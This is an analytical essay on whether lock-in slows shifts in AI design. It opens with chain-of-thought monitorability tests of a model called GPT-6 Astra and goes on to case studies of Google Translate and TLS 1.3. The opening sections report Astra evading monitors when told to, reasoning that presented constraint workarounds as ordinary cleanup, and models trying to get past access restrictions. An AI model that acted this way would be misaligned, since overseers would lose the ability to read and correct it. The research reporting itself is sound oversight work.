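The tests behind this statement come mostly from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI gives Astra a task and then puts a question about Astra's behaviour to another model, which serves as the monitor. The question may be whether a hint changed the answer, which steps Astra took through a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then compares the monitor's verdict with the truth. Its score, g-mean², is in essence a product:

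score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero.

OpenAI ran the tests with three kinds of monitor. The monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions also generally did worse on Astra. The monitor that read only the actions and final answers did better on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

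Most of the fall came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in two. One of these used health questions in which a patient had already expressed an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. In a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

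The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tested Astra before release, found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models but still generally understandable, so legibility held up fairly well. Astra seems mainly to have needed written reasoning less (necessity) and to have produced less of it when it wasn't needed (propensity), a distinction drawn by Korbak and colleagues.

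Astra is also much better at controlling the form of its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by adding an instruction, such as to reason entirely in lowercase, to an ordinary exam question. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for its own purposes. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

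OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, the monitor relied on the chain of thought to judge whether behaviour was misaligned, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could collect fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests of what the model did are stronger evidence. In one that placed a warning or an access restriction in the model's way, Sol tried to get round it in 64 percent of attempts and Astra in 19 percent.

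### Half an hour of work without written reasoning

AISI also measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics. It estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the new estimate, because a model trained on some of the problems could recall the answers instead of working them out.

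A second estimate, from the September 2026 post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers more subjects. It uses 37 sets of problems from *Think Fast*, a study that tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 in the same way. The table gives some of the results as percentages of problems solved without written reasoning.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
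| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra did too well for the usual method to give a reliable time horizon. Researchers find the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on problems of different lengths and taking the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the problem sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the short-answer sets gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a likely range of 8 minutes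 to 1 hour.

The fitted curve is roughly

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the time a person needs, in minutes. It gives 50 percent at 18.7 minutes, 80 percent at a minute and a half and about 34 percent at an hour. A time horizon of this kind is therefore not a length of task that the model can do reliably. Astra's ability is also very uneven, since the horizon for one kind of number puzzle was only about 15 seconds.

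A commenter on the post objected that nothing in the data supports the imaginary failures. The testers replied that real failures on short puzzles make success on day-long ones implausible, and that other reasonable assumptions keep the central estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Their competition mathematics problems, which needed no imaginary data, gave a horizon of about 24 minutes, close to AISI's figure. Perhaps the safest reading is that Astra's horizon is several times as long as its predecessor's and that nobody has measured it well.

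Even the low end is ahead of the earlier forecast in *Think Fast*. The paper estimated GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon at 3 minutes, and its median forecast was that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The testers also added meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 500, after each competition problem, and Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they contain no reasoning for a monitor to read.

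### The dispute over the cause

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's explanation three days after the launch. Pachocki argues that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, which blurs the line meant to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Pachocki also says that models have become better at steering their own thoughts and that better pretraining has made them much more capable before they write any reasoning, but does not list looping as a reason.

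Developers track the quality of pretraining with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sample and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better. Lower perplexity might go with more silent reasoning, because much of what people write states a result without the working. A model that has just read "37 times 46 is" can predict the next token well only if it does the multiplication, or remembers the answer, within a single forward pass.

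OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of data written by other models. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the researchers used two proxies, how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. They found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make the reasoning easier for the model to control. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

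This supports Pachocki's account of pretraining and complicates his remark about architecture. Both can be true if monitorability would have fallen anyway and architecture can make it fall further. OpenAI's earlier denial was also narrower than it may have sounded. In the system card, the company is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That leaves open whether they helped lengthen its no-CoT horizon, the effect critics expected from looping.

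Critics accept that better pretraining matters but think Astra's jump is too large for pretraining alone to explain. According to draganover, improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without written reasoning, and architectural changes such as looping can add to those gains. Some of the post's figures are available only second-hand, in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary. According to the summary, Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line through earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, lies about 8 above it on another. If these figures are right, the newer model has not returned to the old trend. Deviations this large would rule out chance if the line were certain, but it is fitted to a limited number of models and has to be extended beyond the best of them.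 OpenAI includes Astra in the data for its own trend line, which makes the model look closer to the trend.

Perplexity and looping are also hard to separate as causes. Developers loop layers partly because a looped model predicts text better for its size, so some of the effect of looping would appear in the data as lower perplexity. Separating them would require comparing a looped and an ordinary model with the same perplexity, or running Astra with fewer loops, and only OpenAI can do the second.

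Pachocki's ratio doesn't rule out a large effect either. Experiments on open models, which the blog post on Astra's architecture cites with some caution, suggest that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. By that rule, a model with m times the layers has a horizon longer by a factor of

2^(ln m / ln 1.3)

For m = 2 this comes to about 6.2. AISI found that Astra's horizon was 8.6 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol, or by how much. But "within a factor of two" could be accurate even if what the model can do unseen has changed greatly.

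Astra is not an isolated case. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests of models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

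### Whether competition will turn up the loops

Greenblatt's main worry after Pachocki's reply was about later models. He pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up, either at once or after a little more training. A developer has to fix an ordinary model's depth before training, but can train a looped model with few loops and raise the number afterwards. Geiping and colleagues did roughly this with Huginn, which seldom ran 64 loops in training but could use that many later. Other companies might also go further than OpenAI. Several experts Kahn spoke to were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself.

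Research on looped models suggests that the number of loops can be raised only so far. Huginn used an average of 32 loops in training, but the larger or more thoroughly trained models that followed used fewer, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie. An AI-written survey, quoted in the blog post on Astra's architecture, describes experiments by Fu and colleagues in which small looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A more stable version could be trained with up to twelve. None of these models comes near Astra's scale, so the best number of loops for Astra may be different.

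The compute needed for extra loops also matters. A hypothetical model has 60 layers, 30 of which form a loop. It gains three points on a benchmark each time the number of layers a token passes through doubles, in line with the logarithmic rule found for small looped models.

| Loops | Layer runs per token | Computation (two loops = 1) | Points gained over two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
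| 4 | 150 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 270 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 510 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

Going from two loops to four adds 2.2 points for two thirds more computation. Going from eight to sixteen adds 2.7 points, but the increase in computation is four times as large. The developer could spend the same money on letting the model write a longer chain of thought. As long as that improves accuracy more than adding loops would, competition favours longer chains of thought, and a race to hundreds of loops looks unlikely. A race from two loops to four, or from four to eight, is easier to imagine.

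People disagree about how much those early steps matter. One view in the comments on the blog post is that looping is no more concerning than any other way of giving a model more computation between tokens. The post's author agrees when comparing models of equal depth, but expects looping to make very deep models much more likely. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked specialists in circuit complexity and reports that they agree a limit on depth must be very low to be of much use. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". That standard is far stricter than the threshold of 100,000 serial operations in the prediction market on text-based AI, which a model as deep as GPT-3 would reach only after about 250 loops. If Irving is right, diminishing returns may not stop the number of loops from growing until well after the limit on depth has stopped providing useful protection.

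### What customers had to change

Customers used Astra through the same kind of interface as before. The testers who estimated its time horizon ran benchmarks built for earlier models. They changed the system prompt, asked for low reasoning effort, and took one answer to each question instead of eight because Astra does not accept the setting that varies its answers. These changes required no new software, and nothing suggests that looping was the reason for any of them. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation suite also ran on Astra, but returned lower scores.

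Providers could also keep billing by the token. The cost estimates in OpenAI's system card still count input, cached and output tokens, and a provider whose model writes less can raise the price per token. Suppose a task used to take 10,000 output tokens at $30 per million, or 30 cents. If the new model needs 5,000 tokens at $50 per million, the customer pays 25 cents, a sixth less, and the invoice keeps the same columns.

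Observability tools already had no access to reasoning text, because OpenAI had withheld it from customers since its first reasoning model. At most, they could have recorded a drop in the number of reasoning tokens, which a customer would probably welcome as a saving. AISI found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring by outsiders who depend on the summaries.

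OpenAI bore most of the new expense. It extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". In terms of the earlier calculation, the switching cost, C, was close to zero for customers, and the loss from less readable reasoning, V, fell almost entirely on the developer and the public. The resistance that Hashim and Kahn describe came from safety researchers, not from businesses whose products had stopped working.

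Lock-in may still block a sudden move to wordless reasoning while allowing smaller steps towards it. Suppose such a design would be worth $600 million a year to a developer. Adopting it all at once would require $200 million of new software, because the design doesn't fit the existing system, and the developer would lose $900 million worth of ability to catch bugs and misbehaviour. The developer would refuse, because the total cost of $1.1 billion is more than the $600 million gain.

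The developer could instead make the same change in six steps, each worth $100 million. Every step keeps the token interface and needs only $2 million of software. The monitoring lost at each step is worth $20 million, $40 million, $90 million, $150 million, $250 million and $350 million in turn. The developer takes the first three steps, because each costs less than it brings in, and stops before the fourth. By then it has given up monitoring worth $150 million without ever facing the $200 million software barrier. It would take the fourth step too if competition doubled the value of each step, or if its tests detected only half of the loss. The figures are invented, but underestimating the loss is a real possibility for any company that finds misbehaviour mainly through the monitoring that is getting weaker.

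Gradual change is also hard for regulators, customers and employees to oppose. They could easily object to a design that abolished written reasoning at once, but when a model has somewhat greater depth, shorter reasoning and better behaviour on most tests, they can point only to a worse score on a measure that few of them follow. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further fall in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card does not give the limit.

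Infrastructure lock-in hinders better pretraining even less than it hinders looping, because better pretraining changes neither the architecture nor the interface. Developers also pursue it because it makes models better at almost everything. Even if a company never looped a layer, its models would need written reasoning for fewer tasks each year, and its customers' software would run as before.

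## Google Translate: two replacements of a working system

Google has replaced the system behind Google Translate twice, first in 2016 and 2017 and again by 2020, while leaving the interface almost unchanged. The system it abandoned in 2016 still worked, and hundreds of engineers had spent ten years building it. If past investment could keep an AI company from replacing a design, it should have done so here.

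### Ten years of phrase-based translation

Google launched Translate in 2006 with phrase-based machine translation. The software split a sentence into words and short phrases, looked them up in a large table of likely translations, and applied rules to fix the word endings and order. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that the software translated these pieces largely independently. The results therefore often fitted together badly.

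By 2016 Google Translate covered 103 languages and translated 140 billion words a day. To do this, Google had to build and maintain many separate systems (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat 2016, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*). *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus 2016), a history of the project for the *New York Times Magazine*, reports that there were 150 models and that improvements had slowed over the previous four years.

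In neural translation, an encoder turns the whole sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to write the translation one piece at a time. In the early versions, both were recurrent neural networks, which go through a sentence in order and carry a running summary of fixed size from each word to the next. Researchers at Google and at universities in Canada and Germany published the main ideas in September 2014. Google's prototype did badly on sentences of more than about seven words, because the whole sentence had to fit into the final summary. Attention, which came from the university research, let the decoder use the encoder's numbers for every word of the original. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on the academic neural systems, told Communications of the ACM that Google's system no longer beat them at a translation workshop in 2015.

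### Stopping work on the old system

A small team at Google began rebuilding the neural system for production in September 2015. In February 2016, two leaders of the research group Google Brain proposed to Macduff Hughes, the head of Translate, that the neural system replace the phrase-based one. Hughes thought the replacement might take three years.

A month later the team compared the two systems on English and French. The neural system scored seven points higher on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Engineers considered a one-point gain very good, and Hughes's team had gained less than 3.5 points in four years. In mid-March, Hughes suspended all projects on the old system. The neural system still took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence, and nobody knew how to make it fast enough.

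Google moved all Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to the neural system in September 2016. The system covered eight languages by November and 97 by August 2017, according to *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017). It had therefore replaced the phrase-based system for almost all languages within 17 months of Hughes's decision.

More than a hundred people eventually worked on the replacement. At the $500,000 a year per engineer assumed earlier, a hundred people would cost $50 million for a full year, five times the labour cost assumed for adapting serving software to a new design. However, many joined late, and the figure excludes chips. Google did this work for a product that earned very little revenue.

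Competition helps explain why. Baidu published similar results in June 2016, while Google was still preparing its launch. Google's Eric Lehman later wrote in an internal message, quoted by Willison (2024), that in translation "past advantages were sort of wiped out" by deep learning, and that a small startup still beat Google's new system on benchmarks. A decade of investment in the old method did little to protect Google from rivals who started with the new one.

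### What a 60 percent cut in errors means

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report that the neural system reduced translation errors by 60 percent. Nobody counted errors to get this figure. People fluent in both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the reduction is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed:

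reduction = (new − old) / (human − old)

| Direction | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

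For Chinese to English, the neural system gained 0.569 points out of a possible 0.942, or 60 percent. Across all six directions, it gained between 0.3 and 0.6 points on the six-point scale. These gains are smaller than "60 percent fewer errors" suggests, but they matched the old system's total improvement over its lifetime, and exceeded it in some languages.

The test used 500 fairly simple, isolated sentences per direction, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, whereas many users type in fragments. The neural system also made some strange new mistakes. Schuster's examples include "5 days ago", which became "six days ago" in Korean, and "xxx", which became "Oxford dictionary" in Chinese. Google accepted these failures in return for better translations on average.

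### From ten seconds to a fifth of a second

To find out how fast the system had to be, the Translate team added fake delays for a small percentage of users. These users didn't notice when a translation took five times as long, but they did when it took eight times as long. Engineers then cut the time per sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 seconds in two months, using better algorithms and a new chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

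Google had designed the TPU for neural networks in general. Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, had calculated that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would need two or three times as many computers. TPUs save time by doing less precise arithmetic. Wu and colleagues stored each of the model's weights as a whole number from −127 to 127:

stored weight = round(127 × w / m)

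Here w is the original weight and m is the largest absolute value in the same row of the weight matrix. If m is 0.8, a weight of 0.31 becomes 49, which stands for about 0.309. These small rounding errors can grow from one step of a recurrent network to the next, so the team trained the model to keep its running values within a narrow range. Translation quality did not suffer. The BLEU score was 31.21 on the TPU and 31.20 on ordinary processors.

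A server took 1,322 seconds to translate 6,003 test sentences with only ordinary processors, 384 seconds with a TPU, and 3,028 seconds with a graphics card (GPU). The GPU was slowest partly because it had to exchange data with the main processor at every step. If an average sentence has 20 words and requests arrive evenly, Translate's 140 billion words a day come to 81,000 sentences a second. At the tested speeds, Google would have needed about 18,000 servers without TPUs, or 5,200 with one TPU each.

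By this estimate, the switch would have been possible but expensive on ordinary processors, though the test measured total output, not how long each user waits. The engineers were more pessimistic. Zhifeng Chen told Lewis-Kraus that "without T.P.U.s, it definitely wasn't going to work". Even with T.P.U.s, Yonghui Wu spent two months beside a hardware engineer working out why the chips did not run the model properly.

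### A transformer to read, a recurrent network to write

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, before Translate had finished its first switch. Transformers soon beat the 2016 system on translation benchmarks. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, asked how much of this came from the architecture and how much from the training techniques that came with it. They applied the techniques to a recurrent network and also combined parts of the two designs. These are their BLEU scores for English to French:

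| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 2016 version | Recurrent, 2016 version | 38.95 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| Improved recurrent | Improved recurrent | 41.00 |
| Transformer | Improved recurrent | 41.12 |
| Improved recurrent | Transformer | 39.92 |

The improved recurrent network did slightly better than the transformer. The best combination in the table beat the recurrent network by only 0.12 BLEU points, which is within the normal variation of the scores. Readers would hardly notice such a difference. When Wu and colleagues trained their models to raise BLEU directly, the score rose by 0.8 points but human ratings did not improve.

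Caswell and Liang (2020) confirm in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google replaced the 2016 system with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder. They explain that the transformer decoder was not significantly better and that the recurrent one was "much faster at inference time", when the model is in use. A transformer decoder has to look back over everything it has written at each step, while a recurrent one only updates its summary.

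Google reported an average gain of 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages, and 7 points for the 50 with the least training data. Besides changing the architecture, it had collected cleaner data, generated artificial training examples and trained one large model on many languages. In the English-to-French research, the hybrid gained 2.2 points over the 2016 system, and the improved recurrent network gained nearly as much. The new architecture probably accounted for only a small part of the 5 points.

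| | Recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Research published | September 2014 | June 2017 (transformer); April 2018 (hybrid) |
| In use | September 2016 (first direction); August 2017 (97 languages) | By June 2020, probably within the previous year |
| Time from research to use | 2 years for the first direction; about 3 for 97 languages | 2 to 3 years from the transformer; 1 to 2 from the hybrid |
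| Reported gain | 58 to 87% of the gap to human translators | 5 BLEU points, including better data and training |

Serving cost determined which parts of the transformer Google used, but Google still used some of them. Developers of looped models make a similar choice when they add depth but keep the tokens that existing servers handle well.

The recurrent decoder's advantage may also have been temporary. The Japanese technology writer 石井 (2026) reports in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that Translate's Android app in Japan now offers an "advanced" text model built on Gemini beside a "classic" one. Google built its Gemini models as transformers from the start, so it now seems willing to use a transformer to generate the translation as well as to process the source text. Delay still matters in speech. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports that the latest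 Gemini speech translator starts after 1.83 seconds instead of 3.20, although the words that follow arrive later on average than before.

### How far the hardware lottery explains this

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications involved. Progress came when researchers tried GPUs, chips built for graphics and video games. In 2012, a Google network that learned to recognise cats needed 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

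Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. Capsule networks, an experimental design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

Several parts of the Translate story fit this argument. Neural translation became practical at Google's scale only with suitable chips, and the engineers shaped the model to fit them. They let only the encoder's lowest layer read sentences in both directions, because more such layers would have had to run one after another instead of in parallel on eight GPUs. Perhaps the best evidence is the comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which their improved recurrent network matched the transformer on quality but took five days to train on 32 GPUs, while the transformer took five days on 16. The transformer's later success is probably due in good part to how well it uses parallel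 chips.

The first replacement is harder to explain this way, because the phrase-based system already ran well on Google's computers and Google still replaced it. Google also had chips made for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes the general point that researchers can influence hardware design as well as adapt to it. Dean considered special-purpose chips a bad idea in most cases, but thought neural networks were general enough to justify one. TPUs committed Google to matrix multiplication but left it free to change the network, and they later ran transformers too. Hooker concedes that such cases are hard to settle, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

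*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion. Google has since released DiffusionGemma, so developers have not neglected it entirely. Hardware is only a small obstacle to looped models, because they repeat multiplications that the chips already do well. It is a larger obstacle to designs that feed a hidden state back at every token, because training them exactly would leave most of a chip idle.

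Such a mismatch can delay a switch by years. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million. Google avoided most of that wait because it had nearly finished designing the TPU when the key translation research appeared in 2014. If it had started designing the chip in spring 2016, and if Chen was right that the system needed TPUs, neural translation might not have launched until 2018 or 2019.

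### What one company's decision leaves out

Google controlled the training data, models, servers, chips and app, so no other company had to agree to the change. Users still put text in and got text out, so they didn't have to retrain as David's typists would have. Hughes could stop a decade of work with one email. A large AI developer can decide nearly as freely about the models it trains, but a standard shared by many companies would be harder to abandon.

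The gain was also unusually large and easy to see, and a company that switches for seven BLEU points might not switch for one. The 2020 change does not show how small a gain would be enough either, because Google introduced the new architecture together with many other improvements.

The switch also put no safety property at risk. In the terms used earlier, the gain G was large, the switching cost C was affordable, and V, the company's loss from giving up a useful property, was close to zero. The closest thing to readable reasoning was the phrase table, where an engineer could look up the entry behind a bad translation, which isn't possible with a neural network. Losing this debugging aid does not seem to have delayed anyone, but no regulator, customer or outside monitor depended on it, so nobody outside Google had a reason to object.

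## TLS 1.3 and the end of passive network inspection

Older versions of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, incidentally let companies decrypt recorded traffic on their own networks. Banks and other large firms built fraud detection, fault-finding and security monitoring on this ability. TLS 1.3, which became a standard in August 2018 as RFC 8446, removed the key exchange method that made it possible. The firms spent about two years trying to get the ability back into the standard, and failed.

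### How one key opened every recording

A browser and a server need a shared secret before they can encrypt anything. In RSA key exchange, the browser makes up the secret and encrypts it with the server's public key, so that only the server's private key can recover it:

sent = secret^e mod n

secret = sent^d mod n

Here n and e are public, d is the private key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a secret of 4 is encrypted as 4^3 mod 33 = 31 and decrypted as 31^7 mod 33 = 4. In practice, n usually has more than 600 digits.

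A server typically kept the same private key for months or years. Anyone with a copy of that key and a recording of the traffic could recover the secret for each connection and read everything sent. A company could therefore give its key to a monitoring device and feed the device a copy of the traffic. Engineers call this passive decryption because the device only listens, so it does not slow the connection down. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* that the key could decrypt past, present and future traffic for as long as it stayed in use.

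A thief or a spy agency with the key could do the same. A protocol has forward secrecy if stealing a server's long-term key does not expose earlier conversations. TLS 1.3 provides it through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which uses two public numbers, g and p. The browser picks a random number a and sends g^a mod p, and the server picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own number, and both get g^(ab) mod p. If p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both get 2.

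Both sides then delete their random numbers. The server's long-term key only proves its identity, so a monitoring device with a copy of that key can no longer decrypt the traffic. TLS 1.2 offered both this method and RSA key exchange, and many firms chose RSA inside their own networks.

### Why banks wanted to read their own traffic

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology division of a US financial industry group, wrote to the working group that designs TLS. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Almost all of them ran TLS internally and had invested heavily in passive decryption, which they used to look for fraud, malware and confidential data leaving the network. They were also legally required to keep readable records of what brokers and some other employees wrote, and those messages now travelled over TLS.

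Passive decryption also helped engineers find faults. A payment may pass through a load balancer, which shares out requests among servers, then a web server and several systems behind it. When a payment fails, engineers can follow it through recordings made at each stage. Server logs are a poor substitute because they help only if a programmer anticipated the problem and wrote a log message in the right place.

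Another reason to watch the network, according to Souppaya and colleagues, is that a compromised machine may not report the attack. Kennedy made a similar point about supervised employees, who could tamper with monitoring software on their own computers. Traffic was useful evidence because it did not depend on the cooperation of whoever was under suspicion. Safety researchers value the text bottleneck in AI models for much the same reason, since a model that needs written reasoning cannot simply leave it out.

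### An objection two and a half years late

The working group belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body where anyone can join the discussion and decisions need rough consensus. On 26 March 2014, the group's chairs asked the mailing list to confirm a proposal to remove RSA key exchange. According to *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3* (Salowey, 2014), RSA key exchange lacked forward secrecy, let only the browser contribute to the secret, and was getting weaker with time. Removing it would make the protocol's security easier to analyse. The chairs confirmed the decision a month later, and the trade press covered it that May.

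BITS did not object until 22 September 2016, when Kennedy wrote of having only "recently learned" of the change. Kennedy asked the group to delay its final review until the group had adopted a workable alternative. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered "no" and explained, "We're trying to build a more secure internet." The standard was already in its fifteenth draft, and the group had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

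Others on the list were also unsympathetic. In the thread *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Rich Salz wrote that nothing had ever stopped network operators from taking part. Hannes Tschofenig suggested that the firms had relied on an architecture that "wasn't necessarily sound to begin with".

The firms' lateness is understandable. They had bought monitoring equipment, but nobody had promised them that TLS would stay decryptable, so they had no supplier to warn them and no contract to renegotiate. People who benefit from an accidental safeguard may not realise that they need to follow the decisions that could end it.

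### Two attempts to restore visibility

In November 2016, the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed a way to keep passive inspection working under TLS 1.3. Green, Droms and colleagues (2017) set it out more fully in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. A server inside a company's network would keep using the same number b instead of picking a new one for each connection, and the company could give b to its monitoring devices. Connections from the internet would end at the load balancer and keep full forward secrecy. Browsers and other client software would need no changes.

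Green and colleagues admitted that this was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties". Anyone who stole b could decrypt every recorded connection that had used it. At a meeting in Prague in July 2017, the chairs asked participants to hum for or against working on the problem. Russ Housley, a co-author of the draft, reported that the room was evenly split.

One complaint was that the client would not know that a third party could read the connection. Housley and Droms (2018), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, tried to address this by requiring both ends to agree. The client would signal its willingness at the start of the connection, and the server would then send the connection's secrets, encrypted so that only an authorised monitor could read them.

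The working group discussed this at a meeting in London on 19 March 2018. Supporters argued that companies needed to decrypt traffic live, to monitor fraud and performance, and afterwards, to find faults. They also thought that a refusal could reduce security, because firms would stay on an old version of TLS or stop encrypting internal traffic. Proxies, which are devices that decrypt traffic along its path, would in their view add delay and cost at every point where a company wanted to look.

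Opponents doubted that anyone could confine the mechanism to company networks. According to the IETF's minutes (2018), Ted Lemon warned that governments might require operators to hand over the keys. Daniel Kahn Gillmor asked whether a client could tell who would receive the keys, and it could not. Stephen Farrell objected that nobody had analysed the extension as thoroughly as TLS 1.3. Another participant asked how much more the extension would cost than proxies, which needed no change to the standard. Supporters weakened their case by acknowledging that some clients, such as payment terminals in shops, would be outside the data centre.

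The chairs recorded "no consensus to adopt". IP-Watch's *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* reported that BITS responded with a press release accusing the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks".

The firms had shown a real need, but the working group was writing one protocol for everybody. A feature that lets a bank read its own traffic would also let a government read a newspaper's traffic if it got the keys. Some large companies already used forward secrecy internally and had paid for other ways to monitor their systems, which made it harder to argue that the feature was indispensable.

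The European standards body ETSI then published its own variant. Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients reject static DH*, described it as very similar to the proposal by Green and colleagues, said it addressed none of the earlier concerns, and proposed that clients refuse to connect to servers that used it. The firms now had a standard that allowed passive decryption, but it came from a different body and could not change TLS 1.3 itself.

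### How faulty equipment changed the protocol

Faulty network equipment led to changes in TLS 1.3, though the banks' arguments had not. Many companies and mobile networks use middleboxes, devices between the user and the server that inspect or filter traffic. Manufacturers had often tested these devices only against the TLS traffic of the day. Some of them broke connections that contained anything unfamiliar, even in parts of the protocol designed to be changeable.

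Servers caused the first problem with deploying TLS 1.3. A browser opens a connection by stating the newest version of TLS it supports, and an older server should reply with the newest version it supports. When browsers offered TLS 1.3, more than 3 percent of servers in many measurements disconnected instead. The designers therefore listed TLS 1.2 as the version in the opening message and put the real version in a separate field that old servers ignored. Chrome and Firefox then tried the new protocol on some of their users. Sullivan reports in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a December 2017 post for the network company Cloudflare, that failures were much more common than with TLS 1.2, and that for some people no site worked over TLS 1.3.

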